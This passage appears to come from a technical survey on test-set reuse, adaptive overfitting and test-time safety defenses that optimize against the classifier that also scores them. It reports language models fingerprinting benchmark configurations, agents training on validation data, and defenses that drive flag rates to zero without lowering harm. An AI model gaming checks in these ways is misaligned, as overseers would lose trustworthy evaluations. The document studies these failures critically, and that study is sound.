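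Adding more noise reduces overfitting but makes each answer less accurate. If each answer carries normal noise with standard deviation s, the noise adds an error of about s. Overfitting adds an error of about √k/(n·s), which shrinks as s grows because more noise hides more of the sample. The two errors are equal at s = k^(1/4)/√n, which is also the method's error, up to logarithmic factors. Dwork and colleagues first proved a weaker rate, about k^(1/5)/n^(2/5). *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) then proved the better rate by tightening the link between privacy and accuracy.

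For 10,000 samples, the three rates give the following errors in percentage points, leaving out constants and, for the adaptive columns, logarithmic factors:

| Number of queries | Fixed in advance, √(log k / n) | Adaptive, exact averages, √(k/n) | Adaptive, noisy answers, k^(1/4)/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 32 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 100 | 10 |

The constants matter a great deal at realistic sizes. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2020) compares noisy answers with sample splitting, which divides the data into k parts and uses a fresh part for each query. The paper considerably improves the known bounds for noisy answers, but they still beat splitting only when the dataset and the number of queries are both large. For 10 queries on 10,000 samples at 95% confidence, the paper's formula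 bounds the error of noisy answers at about 11 points, while Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of splitting at 5. At 100 queries the bounds are 18 points for noisy answers and 20 for splitting, and at 1,000 they are 32 and 73. A team that plans to look at its test prompts ten times is therefore better off dividing them into ten parts.

### Thresholdout

Adding noise to every answer is unnecessary if most queries do not overfit. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives an algorithm, Thresholdout, that consults the holdout sparingly. The analyst has full access to a training set but can reach the holdout only through the algorithm. Thresholdout's settings are a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B, which is the number of times it may reveal a holdout value. All the noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which is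 symmetric, with a sharp peak at zero and exponential tails.

1. The algorithm adds noise of scale 2σ to T to get a working threshold.
2. The analyst submits a query φ. If the budget is used up, the algorithm stops answering.
3. Otherwise it computes the average of φ on the training set and on the holdout, and draws fresh noise of scale 4σ.
4. If the two averages differ by no more than the working threshold plus this noise, the algorithm returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
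5. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the holdout average plus noise of scale σ, reduces the budget by one and draws a new working threshold.

Step 4 includes noise because even the comparison leaks information. Without the noise, an analyst could submit queries very close to the threshold and learn the holdout average from the point where the response changes.

The guarantee is that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance τ of the truth until the budget runs out. The number of holdout samples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries and roughly the square root of the budget B. An analyst can therefore make a huge number of queries as long as few of them overfit. But the constants in the proof are far from practical. For 100 queries, a tolerance of 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem requires about 1.4 million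 holdout samples. Dwork and colleagues say they don't intend these values for direct use, and they chose much looser settings for their experiment.

The experiment used 20,000 synthetic examples, split evenly between training and holdout. Each example had 10,000 attributes drawn from a normal distribution and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate. The simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded a cut-off in both. It then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations in a vote. With an ordinary holdout, the reported accuracy was over 63% on both sets, so comparing the two scores did not reveal the overfitting. With Thresholdout, the analyst did not overfit to the holdout, and the reported accuracy was within about 4 percentage points of the true accuracy, matching the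 threshold setting. In a second run, 20 of the attributes carried a weak real signal, and the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier.

Cross-validation and bootstrapping, two common ways of resampling data, would not have solved the problem, according to Dwork and colleagues. Both would still have used the same data to check the individual attributes and to validate the final classifier.

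Rogers and colleagues propose a more practical relative of Thresholdout called Guess and Check. For each query, the analyst uses any method they like to produce an estimate and a margin of error from one part of the data. The algorithm checks this guess against a holdout and releases it unchanged if it passes. If it fails, the algorithm releases a rounded holdout value instead and requires stronger evidence for later guesses. The margins are valid even if the guessing method is poor. In tests with plausible query strategies, Guess and Check beat the worst-case bounds by orders of magnitude and beat sample splitting at modest sample sizes.

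### The Ladder

A competition leaderboard only has to show the best result so far, which is easier than answering every query. Blum and Hardt use this in the Ladder mechanism, which stores the lowest error rate it has released and computes each new submission's error rate on the hidden labels. If the new rate is lower than the stored one by more than a step size η, the mechanism rounds it to a multiple of η, then releases and stores the rounded value. Otherwise it repeats the old value, so the participant learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

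The proof returns to the union bound and counts histories of feedback. An error rate starts at no more than 1 and falls by at least about η with each release, so there can be only about 1/η releases. To specify a history, one needs to say at which of the k submissions each release happened and what value it had. The logarithm of the number of histories is therefore about (1/η)·log(k/η), instead of being proportional to k. Putting this into Hoeffding's inequality gives a sampling error of about √(log(k/η)/(η·n)), to which one adds η for the improvements that the mechanism ignores. The best η makes the two terms equal, and the total error is then of order

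(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

For 1,000 submissions on 10,000 labels, this bound is about 12 points before constants. That is a weak numerical guarantee, but it barely grows with k. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can do better than order √(log k / n), even for submissions fixed in advance.

In practice the Ladder did much better than its bound. Under the voting attack, a version that sets its own step size by a significance test showed only about as much bias as expected from the best of k random labelings. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The Ladder's rankings were very close to Kaggle's, with no statistically significant differences. That competition had shown little overfitting, so the replay tests whether the Ladder is usable rather than whether it prevents overfitting.

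The Ladder's protection applies per participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that if one participant holds M accounts, the number of samples the Ladder needs for an error of ε grows as M/ε³. The number presumably grows in a similar way when several teams share what they learn from their separate scores.

### Limits on any method

With n samples, answering with exact averages can fail after about n adaptive queries. Adding noise to the answers extends this to about n². Two papers show that efficient methods can't answer many more if every answer must be accurate. Hardt and Ullman proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (2014) that no computationally efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptive queries. In *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014), Steinke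 and Ullman lowered this limit to order n², which matches the noisy method up to logarithmic factors. Both results rely on the standard cryptographic assumption that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

The proofs construct an analyst who works out which data points are in the hidden sample. Hardt and Ullman's analyst proceeds in rounds of about n² queries, generated by a fingerprinting code, a tool designed to trace pirated films or software to the buyers who leaked them. If the answers in a round are accurate, they identify one member of the sample. The analyst leaves that point out of later queries and repeats this until only a handful of the sample's points remain unknown. The analyst can then easily find a query for which the remaining points are unrepresentative, and the answer is badly wrong. Encryption keeps the answering algorithm from using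 what the queries reveal about points outside its sample. Steinke and Ullman use an interactive fingerprinting code that identifies all the members with about n² queries in total.

For 1,000 prompts, n² is a million complete runs of the benchmark, and the analyst in the proof knows the true distribution and is trying to cause an error. Ordinary tuning is nothing like this. The result is still useful because it rules out a general-purpose fix that would let developers query a test set without limit. The Ladder avoids the limit because it has a weaker guarantee.

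### When a benchmark has several criteria

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards that report several criteria, such as accuracy on different tasks, safety and cost. Users may weight the criteria as they like, and the leaderboard must show the best score so far under any weighting. A submission produces new feedback only if it beats all earlier ones under at least one weighting, and many more submissions can do that when there are several criteria instead of one.

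In Allouah and Duchi's two-criterion example, three successive models have error rates of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). The second sets a record when both criteria count equally, because its average is 0.4 and the first model's is 0.5. The third sets a record when only the second criterion counts. No model is better than another on both criteria, yet all three generate feedback. Allouah and Duchi call the length of the longest possible sequence of such records, each set by a fixed margin, the "frontier capacity". It can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

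The number of test samples needed for a fixed accuracy depends on this capacity. If the number of criteria stays fixed, the requirement grows like log k, as it does for submissions fixed in advance. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k, the requirement grows like √k, the same rate as for arbitrary adaptive queries, even if the leaderboard reports only an approximate winner and no scores. If users can compare models on only one criterion at a time, the requirement reaches the √k rate when the number of criteria is proportional to k rather than log k. Allouah and Duchi also give a "Frontier Ladder", which releases a noisy profile of a submission only if it clearly improves on earlier ones under some weighting. Its sample size is nearly optimal.

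They tested the danger with an attack on saved results from four language-model benchmarks. The attacker takes two models and builds thousands of random "routers", which send each prompt to one of the two models. It submits them all, keeps those that get favorable feedback and combines them by majority vote, much as in the coin-flip example. Under scalar feedback, the attacker sees a router's total score only when it sets a new record. Under "Pareto" feedback, it sees the task-by-task scores of any router that no earlier submission matches or beats on every task.

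The final router often ranked first against the original models on the reused half of the data, but it never did so on held-out data. Averaged over the four benchmarks, it ranked first on the reused half in 95% of trials under Pareto feedback and 49% under scalar feedback. On HELM Lite, which has ten scenarios, the rates were 99% and 1%. As Allouah and Duchi acknowledge, the attack is deliberate and uses up to 32,768 submissions, so it demonstrates a vulnerability but is little evidence about honest development. Safety benchmarks are still natural examples of rich feedback, since many report harm by category as well as needless refusals and helpfulness.

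### Accept-or-reject feedback for self-improving agents

Automated developers make the problem more pressing because they can run hundreds of rounds against the same test set. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes REUSE, a procedure for agents that repeatedly modify themselves. In each round, the agent proposes K modified versions of the current system. REUSE compares each with the current system on a fixed set of n tasks, and the agent learns only which version, if any, was accepted. The agent may use separate development data without restriction.

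For tasks scored pass or fail, REUSE compares the two versions only on tasks where their results differ. If the new version is no better, it has at most a 50% chance of winning each of these tasks. REUSE therefore calculates the probability that a fair coin would land heads at least as many times as the new version wins, and accepts the new version only if this probability is very small.

How small depends on the number of histories that could have led to this point. Before round t, an agent with p earlier acceptances could have had them in C(t−1, p) combinations of rounds, with K possible versions each time. REUSE gives each comparison an error allowance of

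α · w · v / (C(t−1, p) · K^(p+1))

where α is the permitted probability of any mistake in the whole run, and w and v are weights that shrink as rounds and acceptances accumulate. Since the allowances for all possible histories add up to at most α, an ordinary union bound applies. With probability at least 1 − α, every accepted change is then a real improvement on the underlying distribution of tasks.

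In exchange, later improvements have to be larger. With α = 0.05, eight proposals per round, and 2,000 tasks, a tenth of which versions differ on, the smallest reliably detectable improvement in the first round is 2.7 percentage points by the paper's approximate formula. By round 100, after three acceptances, it is 6.0 points.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE with a language model that proposed changes to a program for classifying types of forest cover. They did 30 runs of 200 rounds each for every test set size. With 2,000 test examples, the simple rule of accepting the best-scoring proposal led to about 390 acceptances across the 30 runs, of which 75 were false improvements. REUSE accepted no false improvements. It accepted about three changes per run instead of thirteen, but the final gain in accuracy was nearly the same, at 7.02 points compared with 7.04. A standard correction that divides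 the error allowance evenly among all possible comparisons also led to no false acceptances, but accuracy rose by only 2.35 points.

In the experiment, the reused test set overstated the final gain under the simple rule by only 0.43 points out of about 7, even though a fifth of the accepted changes were false improvements. This fits the broader record of benchmark reuse, in which overfitting is usually much milder than the worst case.

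### What carries over to safety defenses

These results apply directly to a team that tunes a defense on a reused set of prompts. The team's queries are the thresholds, instructions and numbers of draws it tries. Any search the defense runs on a single prompt is part of φ, so a setting counts as one query whether the defense calls its classifier once or ninety times per prompt. With 400 prompts and 100 settings fixed in advance, the union bound allows an error of about 10 percentage points in each flag rate. The possible error is larger if the team chooses settings after seeing earlier results.

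The guarantees assume, as Sun and colleagues state, that the test prompts are independent draws from the distribution of interest. This is hard to satisfy in safety work because benchmark requests are often hand-picked and attackers change their prompts in response to the defense.

Even when the assumption holds, the theory covers overfitting to the prompts but not exploitation of the classifier. For any defense,

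flag rate on tested prompts − harm rate on new prompts = (flag rate on tested prompts − flag rate on new prompts) + (flag rate on new prompts − harm rate on new prompts)

Thresholdout, the Ladder and REUSE all limit the first bracket. None of them reduces the second, which is the classifier's error on the answers the defense selects.

If a defense resamples until the classifier accepts an answer, φ is 0 for every prompt, tested or new. The first bracket is then zero, and Thresholdout would show that the flag rate generalizes perfectly, even in the earlier example where about 18% of delivered answers were harmful.

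A safety benchmark differs from a Kaggle competition in where the correct labels come from. A competition's holdout contains a fixed, trusted label for each data point, and the organizers can check any number of submissions against it. A safety benchmark contains only prompts. The labels apply to the answers, and each new version of a defense produces new answers that a person or a classifier must label. If careful human readers labeled them every time, φ would measure harm and the guarantees would apply to harm. When the guiding classifier labels them, the guarantees apply to the average label the classifier assigns.

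The theory's bounds are too loose to be useful if the judges are treated as the sample, because there are typically only two or three of them. Using the bounds to limit how far a defense could exploit the judges would also require the judges to be independent draws from a population whose average verdict is correct. Judges trained on similar data are unlikely to be independent, and their average verdict may be wrong about some kinds of harm.

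The same limit applies to accept-or-reject feedback. Suppose an agent improves a defense under REUSE, with the guiding classifier as the scorer. REUSE would certify, with 95% confidence, that every accepted change lowers the classifier's flag rate on new prompts. A change that helped the search find more of the classifier's false negatives would meet that standard.

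## How much benchmarks have been overfitted in practice

Researchers have reused a few public test sets for years without protections such as Thresholdout, so we can compare the worst-case theory with what happened in practice. The best-known case is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Its usual test set has 50,000 images, and researchers have probably scored models on it thousands of times. With k = 5,000 adaptive queries and n = 50,000 images, a worst-case bias of order √(k/n) would be about 32 percentage points before constants, but the overfitting that researchers have measured is far smaller.

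### New test sets for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. They took new images from the original sources and repeated the original selection and labeling process as closely as they could. They then ran a decade's worth of image classifiers on the old and new images.

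Nearly all the models did clearly worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. This looks like overfitting, but there are other possible causes. Recht and colleagues split the fall into three parts:

fall in accuracy = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is the amount by which tuning on the old images inflated the old score. The distribution gap is the effect of any systematic difference between the old and new images. Sampling error was about one point either way at 95% confidence, too small to explain the fall.

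Separating the first two parts requires results from many models. Later models lost less accuracy on the new images than earlier models did. Each point of improvement on the old images corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images. If reusing the old images had inflated the scores, later models should have lost the most, because they came out of more rounds of tuning on those images. The ranking also stayed almost the same. The model in first place on the old ImageNet images came third on the new ones, and AlexNet, a much older network, stayed in 64th place.

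Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. To build the ImageNet set, they had asked paid workers which candidate images showed a given category. Average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test set when they kept only the images that workers chose most consistently, and 12 points lower when they matched the original set's estimated selection rates. The labels were correct in both versions, so a detail of the selection procedure could change accuracy by 14 points.

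This design can't detect overfitting that affects every model about equally, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge. Kaggle competitions provide a cleaner test. Kaggle usually splits a hidden test set at random into a public part, with scores that participants see throughout the competition, and a private part, with scores that they see only at the end. Because a random split removes the distribution gap, the difference between the two scores directly estimates the adaptivity gap.

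*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was mostly within 2 points and was negative about as often as positive. The five competitions with larger gaps all had either a very small test set or a non-random split. Among the top tenth of submissions in the four largest competitions, where more overfitting might be expected, the scores diverged noticeably in two competitions, by about one point, and the public score was higher in only one of them.

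There was probably some mild overfitting. A stricter statistical test found more gaps than chance would produce, especially among top submissions, although it made the idealized assumption that every submission had its own random split. Roelofs and colleagues didn't study changes in rank, because submissions with nearly equal scores swap places by chance. They conclude that overfitting didn't invalidate the competitions' broad findings about which submissions were among the best. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

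### Why reuse did less damage than feared

One explanation is that researchers test similar models. If two models are right and wrong on the same images, chance makes their scores on a test set too high or too low by the same amount, so testing the second adds little risk of a misleading score. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) examined 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent.

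The union bound allows about 257,000 models fixed in advance to be tested on 50,000 images with an error of at most one percentage point. Accounting for the similarity between pairs of models raises that number about fourfold, which is a modest gain because the error bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of models. Mania and colleagues get about 100 million by assuming that all models get a shared set of easy images right and make independent mistakes on the rest. They also found high similarity among models from an automated search that used earlier results to choose what to try next, so the effect isn't limited to models fixed in advance.

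Test sets with more possible labels are harder to overfit. With two labels, learning that a guess is wrong reveals the right answer, but with 1,000 labels it reveals very little. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that the number of queries needed to produce a given bias grows at least in proportion to the number of labels. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later determined how much overfitting is possible. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt also attacked ImageNet, using an existing model's predictions to focus on plausible labels and on images the model was unsure about. Their best attack gained about 3 points from 5,000 queries. Safety evaluations probably get little of this protection, because most judges choose between only two verdicts.

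A third explanation is that winning methods have short descriptions. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores, but the final method is often a brief recipe, such as a type of network, an optimizer and a few settings. If another competent researcher could rebuild the system from that recipe, the system can't depend on much detailed information about the test set. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, credit this argument to Arora and Zhang and test it on AI agents, which are useful here because an experimenter can erase their memory.

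### Research agents that see only a score

In the experiment, an "explorer" agent running Claude Opus repeatedly changed a training program and received the resulting model's score on a validation set, but never saw the validation examples. A second agent summarized the explorer's method in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A third agent, the "reproducer", received only that summary, the training data and some starter code, and had to rebuild the model. The eight tasks included image classification, language modeling and reward modeling.

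The explorer's scores on the validation set and on a separate holdout stayed close together on all eight tasks, even though some runs lasted several hundred rounds. With 32-token summaries, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation score, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The summaries carried information, since reproducers given a blank summary scored only about as well as the explorer's first attempt.

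The matching guarantee is much weaker than these results. For summaries of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, with 5,000 validation examples and 95% confidence, the union bound guarantees only that the rebuilt model's score is off by at most about 19 points. Bertran and colleagues call the bound loose because it counts every possible string of tokens, while real summaries use only a small fraction of them. They got tighter guarantees by limiting the explorer's feedback to whether each model beat the previous best, and the explorer did as well as before or slightly better. On the five classification tasks, the resulting 95% margins were between 0.6 and 2.5 points, and the observed gaps were at most 1.9 points.

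Bertran and colleagues then tried to cause overfitting by giving explorers full access to the validation examples and telling them to maximize the validation score above all else. On five of the eight tasks, they also shrank the validation set. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was now more than 10% better than the holdout result, typically because the explorer had trained on the validation examples. Reproducers with 128-token summaries failed to match the explorer at every one of these 38 checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64. Because access and instructions changed together, we can't tell how much each contributed, but every exploit the explorers used required access to the examples.

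### Overfitting without an instruction to cheat

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) found overfitting under ordinary instructions. In each task, a language model tried to speed up a GPU kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics processor) for scientific computing or cryptography. The model proposed a new version each round, and the test system ran that version on a few configurations, typically three, that differed in features such as problem size. The test system reported speed and correctness for each configuration and kept the new version if its overall score was better. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the winning version once on a configuration that had not been used in the search.

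Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 together produced 53 programs that were at least 5% faster than the starting program on the measured configurations. Sixteen of these (30%) did not transfer to the held-out configuration. Ten were slower than the starting program, four were about as fast, and two gave wrong results.

In nine of the 16 cases, Gallego found that the program treated the measured configurations differently from others. He calls this fingerprinting. For one cryptographic task, every measured configuration used polynomials of degree 2, and Opus wrote a fast path for that degree. Its program was 8.1 times as fast as the starting program on the measured configurations but 10% slower at degree 3. Two more programs had errors in code that the search never ran, and three used strategies that suited only the measured sizes or data. Two others were harmless, because the hardware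 left no room for improvement on the held-out configuration.

The 30% figure also excludes some fingerprinting. Three task descriptions had accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and four winning programs contained a special code path for it and passed. In new runs without the disclosure, such paths disappeared except for one harmless case. On one of the tasks, GPT-5.5's held-out speed fell from 2.3 times to 0.68 times the starting program's speed.

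These rates are rough because Gallego used one chip and ran each combination of task and model once. When he repeated three of the searches, one earlier gain didn't recur, and another search produced a different fingerprint with nearly the same loss on the held-out configuration. Differences in experimental conditions explain much of the contrast with Bertran and colleagues' main experiment. Their explorers saw a single number averaged over thousands of examples, whereas Gallego's models saw separate results for a few configurations, and the programs could read which configuration they were running on.

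### How far the reassurance extends to test-time defenses

This record is fairly reassuring for a developer who tunes a defense by looking only at its total flag rate. On a large set of prompts, ordinary tuning probably inflates the result by about a point or less. Results on small safety benchmarks are less reliable. With 400 prompts, the 95% margin of sampling error alone can reach 5 points either way, and the largest gaps in the studies of reuse were on small or badly split test sets.

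Unlike a Kaggle participant, the defense checks each output with the judge before submitting it. It can do this on any prompt, so its flag rate would be equally low on a public and a private set, and Roelofs and colleagues' comparison of the two would show no overfitting.

A new test set is no more informative than the old one if the classifier that guided the defense still scores the results. Recht and colleagues had people check the new images, so a model's score on them didn't depend on any classifier the model had used. A stable ranking of defenses would also be weak evidence, because defenses with very different harm rates can all have a flag rate of zero under the classifier that guided them.

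The explanation based on short descriptions doesn't show that the harm rate is low either. "Resample until the classifier accepts" is a very short recipe, and a stranger with access to the same classifier could use it to reproduce the low flag rate on any set of prompts. The recipe doesn't need to describe the classifier's mistakes because the defense finds them again each time it runs. A short description is therefore good evidence only that the flag rate will generalize.

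Gallego's experiment is a closer parallel, though none of these studies tested a defense that queries its own judge. If he had timed the degree-2 program again on the same configurations, even with fresh inputs, he would have found roughly the same eightfold gain. He exposed the problem by changing a feature of the test that the search had been able to exploit, which for a test-time defense is the judge. The comparison is limited because the degree-2 program really was faster under the measured conditions, whereas a harmful answer that fools a classifier is no safer. The 30% failure rate therefore can't be used to estimate how much the benefits of safety defenses are overstated.

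## Published test-time defenses scored by their own classifier

Some published defenses report their main safety result using the same classifier that guided their optimization. For example, Saglam and Kalogerias's Test-Time Safety Alignment (TSA) adjusts a prompt's embeddings until OpenAI's Moderation API gives the answer a low score. The paper describes the procedure in enough detail to work out which results the design guaranteed.

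### How TSA gets to zero flagged answers

The API scores an answer between 0 and 1 in 13 categories of harm, and TSA is designed to lower the highest of these scores. Let X be the prompt's embeddings and Φ(X) the highest of the 13 scores for the answer the model generates from them.

1. TSA generates an answer from X and sends it to the API. If Φ(X) is below 0.1, TSA stops.
2. Otherwise, it draws eight sets of random noise, U₁ to U₈, each the same size as X. It generates an answer from each noisy copy X + μUᵢ, where μ sets the amount of noise, and sends these answers to the API too.
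3. It estimates the gradient as g = (1/8) · Σ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] · Uᵢ. If the original answer scores 0.6 and a noisy copy's answer scores 0.4, that copy's noise gets a negative weight, so moving against g means moving toward that copy.
4. It scales g to length one and takes a step of fixed size in the opposite direction. If the new embeddings point too far away from the original ones, it pulls them back.
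5. It returns to step 1, for at most ten rounds in total, and keeps the embeddings with the lowest score so far.

The wording of the prompt never changes. In every case, the tokens closest to the adjusted embeddings were still the original ones.

Saglam and Kalogerias tested TSA on 2,000 harmful requests from the WildJailbreak benchmark and 400 direct requests from HarmBench. Language models had disguised each WildJailbreak request with two to seven jailbreak tactics.

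| Model | WildJailbreak prompts flagged, before → after | Highest score after | HarmBench prompts flagged, before → after | Highest score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17 → 0 | 0.099 | 16 → 0 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-14B | 165 → 0 | 0.100 | 8 → 0 | 0.096 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 218 → 0 | 0.098 | 17 → 0 | 0.100 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (4B) | 126 → 0 | 0.099 | 8 → 0 | 0.097 |
| Gemma 3-1B | 278 → 59 | 0.844 | 42 → 14 | 0.623 |

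TSA eliminated every flag on four of the five models, but not on Gemma. Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that Gemma's safety training may be too thin, or its embeddings too small, for the search to find a harmless answer nearby.

The API supplies every safety score in the table, which is a more serious problem than overfitting to the prompts. Overfitting is a minor concern. For each model, the noise and step size were tuned on 75 prompts by trying 24 to 35 combinations, and most combinations with large steps did about equally well.

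### Results that follow from the stopping rule

TSA's cut-off of 0.1 comes from a post on a developer website. The API's unpublished flagging cut-offs seem to be higher, because GPT-OSS's undefended answers to a set of harmless prompts scored as high as 0.270 without any flags. The API will therefore almost certainly not flag an answer that scores below 0.1.

On the four models where TSA succeeded, the highest score in the table is always between 0.096 and 0.100, because TSA keeps searching until the score falls below 0.1. The flag rates of zero mean that the search always got below 0.1 within ten rounds. This is informative about the search, which can fail, as Gemma's results show. But by the acceptance formula derived earlier, a flag rate of zero is compatible with almost any harm rate.

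*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) describes TIDE, an earlier method by the same researchers that uses this kind of search to make the continuations of pretrained language models less toxic. TIDE lowers the score given by Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service, and stops when the score falls below 0.5. The paper also uses Perspective to evaluate TIDE. One of its measures is the toxicity rate, the share of prompts for which at least one of three continuations scores above 0.5 on Perspective.

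In tests of GPT-2 Large on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, TIDE at one of its settings has nearly the same average toxicity as RAD, a rival method that steers each token with a separately trained reward model (0.156 compared with 0.159, averaging the worst of three continuations per prompt). But TIDE's toxicity rate is 0.3%, about a twentieth of RAD's 6.6%. Another method, DeStein, has a lower average toxicity of 0.116 but a toxicity rate of 6.2%. TIDE's rate is so low because it uses the same threshold as the evaluation, working specifically on continuations that would count as toxic and stopping once they no longer would.

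Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) introduce InferenceGuard in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. The method extends many candidate answers in blocks of 32 tokens. It uses a learned cost model to keep a running total of each candidate's harm, and heavily penalizes any candidate whose total exceeds a budget of 10. They prove that an ideal policy for this problem stays within the budget with probability one.

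The safety rate, which depends on the same cost model and budget, rose from 29.5% to 91.0% on Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and from 75.9% to 100% on the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3. On Beaver, the highest total cost was just under the budget, much as TSA's highest scores were just under 0.1. The practical search fell short of the ideal policy on Alpaca, where 9% of answers went over budget. The guarantee does not cover harmful answers that the cost model gives a low cost.

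The reward model that guided InferenceGuard's search also produced its helpfulness scores. The 2025 version of the paper contains no other evaluation of the answers, apart from some printed examples. Ji and colleagues published a journal version in 2026.

### Harmful answers that never enter the loop

TSA delivers the first answer unchanged if it scores below 0.1. By the paper's count, only 218 of the 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts triggered the search on Llama, so TSA left nearly 1,800 answers unchanged. The true number of searches may be somewhat higher, because 218 is also the number of flagged prompts and an answer can score above 0.1 without being flagged. With GPT-OSS, some unflagged answers clearly did trigger the search. The average score fell from 0.023 to 0.009, a total of about 28 points over 2,000 prompts, and the 17 flagged prompts could account for at most 14 of those points.

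Harmful answers that score below 0.1 before the defense count as safe both before and after it. Suppose the API misses 30% of Llama's harmful answers and never flags a harmless one. The 218 flagged answers would then be 70% of about 311 harmful ones, and the other 93 would remain after the defense. The absolute reduction could still be 218, but a relative reduction of at most 70% would look like 100%. The absolute reduction is too high only if some of the 218 prompts still get harmful answers that the API now misses, or if some of the original answers were harmless.

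Saglam and Kalogerias explain that the API scores how harmful the text is, not whether the model complied, so a refusal that repeats the harmful request can get a high score. When TSA replaces such a refusal with a terser one, the flag count falls but the harm rate doesn't.

The API can also miss harm. Its categories cover harassment, hate, illicit activity, self-harm, sexual content and violence, but none is specifically for disinformation or violations of privacy. The experiments cut answers off at 128 tokens. Saglam and Kalogerias consider this sufficient because any harmful passage within those tokens raises the score, but an answer with a long, harmless introduction could become harmful later.

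Still, there is good reason to think that much of TSA's reduction is real. All five models have had safety training, and refusing is probably the easiest way for them to produce a low-scoring answer. A single step on Llama usually takes the score far below the threshold, whereas scores would cluster just below it if the search mostly found borderline answers. With a stricter threshold of 0.01, the average score was 0.001 after fewer than two steps. These drops suggest a switch from compliance to refusal, but the scores can't confirm it, because a harmful answer that the API completely fails to detect could also score 0.001.

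The paper's check for side effects also relies on the API. Saglam and Kalogerias ran TSA on 210 harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks and found that moderation scores didn't rise. They take this as evidence that TSA leaves the substance of safe answers intact. It does so by design for answers whose initial score is below 0.1. Among the few with higher initial scores, a needless refusal or an incoherent answer would pass the check as easily as a good one.

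Ji and colleagues' results show that this can be a problem in practice. They tested a version of ARGS, a method that selects one token at a time, guided by their cost model. On Beaver it reached a safety rate of 98.4%, but its average helpfulness score was 0.01, compared with 5.83 for the undefended model, and the answers printed in the paper are barely grammatical. They could detect this failure with a separate measure of quality, but TSA's reported results include only moderation scores, flag counts, step counts and running times.

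### Comparisons at an equal query budget

Saglam and Kalogerias compare TSA with three other defenses on Llama. SmoothLLM makes ten copies of the prompt with random character changes, classifies the answers with a judge that checks for fixed phrases, and returns an answer that agrees with the majority verdict. RESTA adds noise to the embeddings of ten copies and takes a majority vote over the first ten tokens. AdaSteer shifts the model's activations in directions estimated beforehand from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless examples.

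On WildJailbreak, the API flagged 218 prompts without a defense, 199 with RESTA, 122 with SmoothLLM, 85 with AdaSteer and none with TSA. On HarmBench, flags rose from 17 without a defense to 25 with RESTA and 22 with AdaSteer. Saglam and Kalogerias attribute TSA's lead to its optimizing the model's inputs directly for low harm. But TSA is also the only one of the four defenses that can query the API, and the comparison can't separate the benefit of this access from that of TSA's gradient.

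Separating them would require giving a simpler method the same number of API calls. A full search of ten rounds uses 90 calls, nine per round. The last eight can't affect the result, because the published procedure never scores the embeddings that the tenth step produces. Most searches are much shorter. On WildJailbreak, they averaged one step for Llama (about ten calls, including the final check), 2.1 steps for Qwen3 (about 20 calls) and 5.7 steps for Gemma (about 52 calls).

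The natural comparison for TSA is best-of-n with the API as the guiding classifier, using n = 10 for Llama and up to 90 for hard prompts. TSA's sampling temperature of 0.1 would make repeated answers to a prompt nearly identical, so best-of-n would need a higher temperature or noisy copies of the embeddings. SmoothLLM and RESTA already generate ten copies, and they would use about as many calls as TSA does on Llama if they kept the copy with the lowest API score instead of taking a vote.

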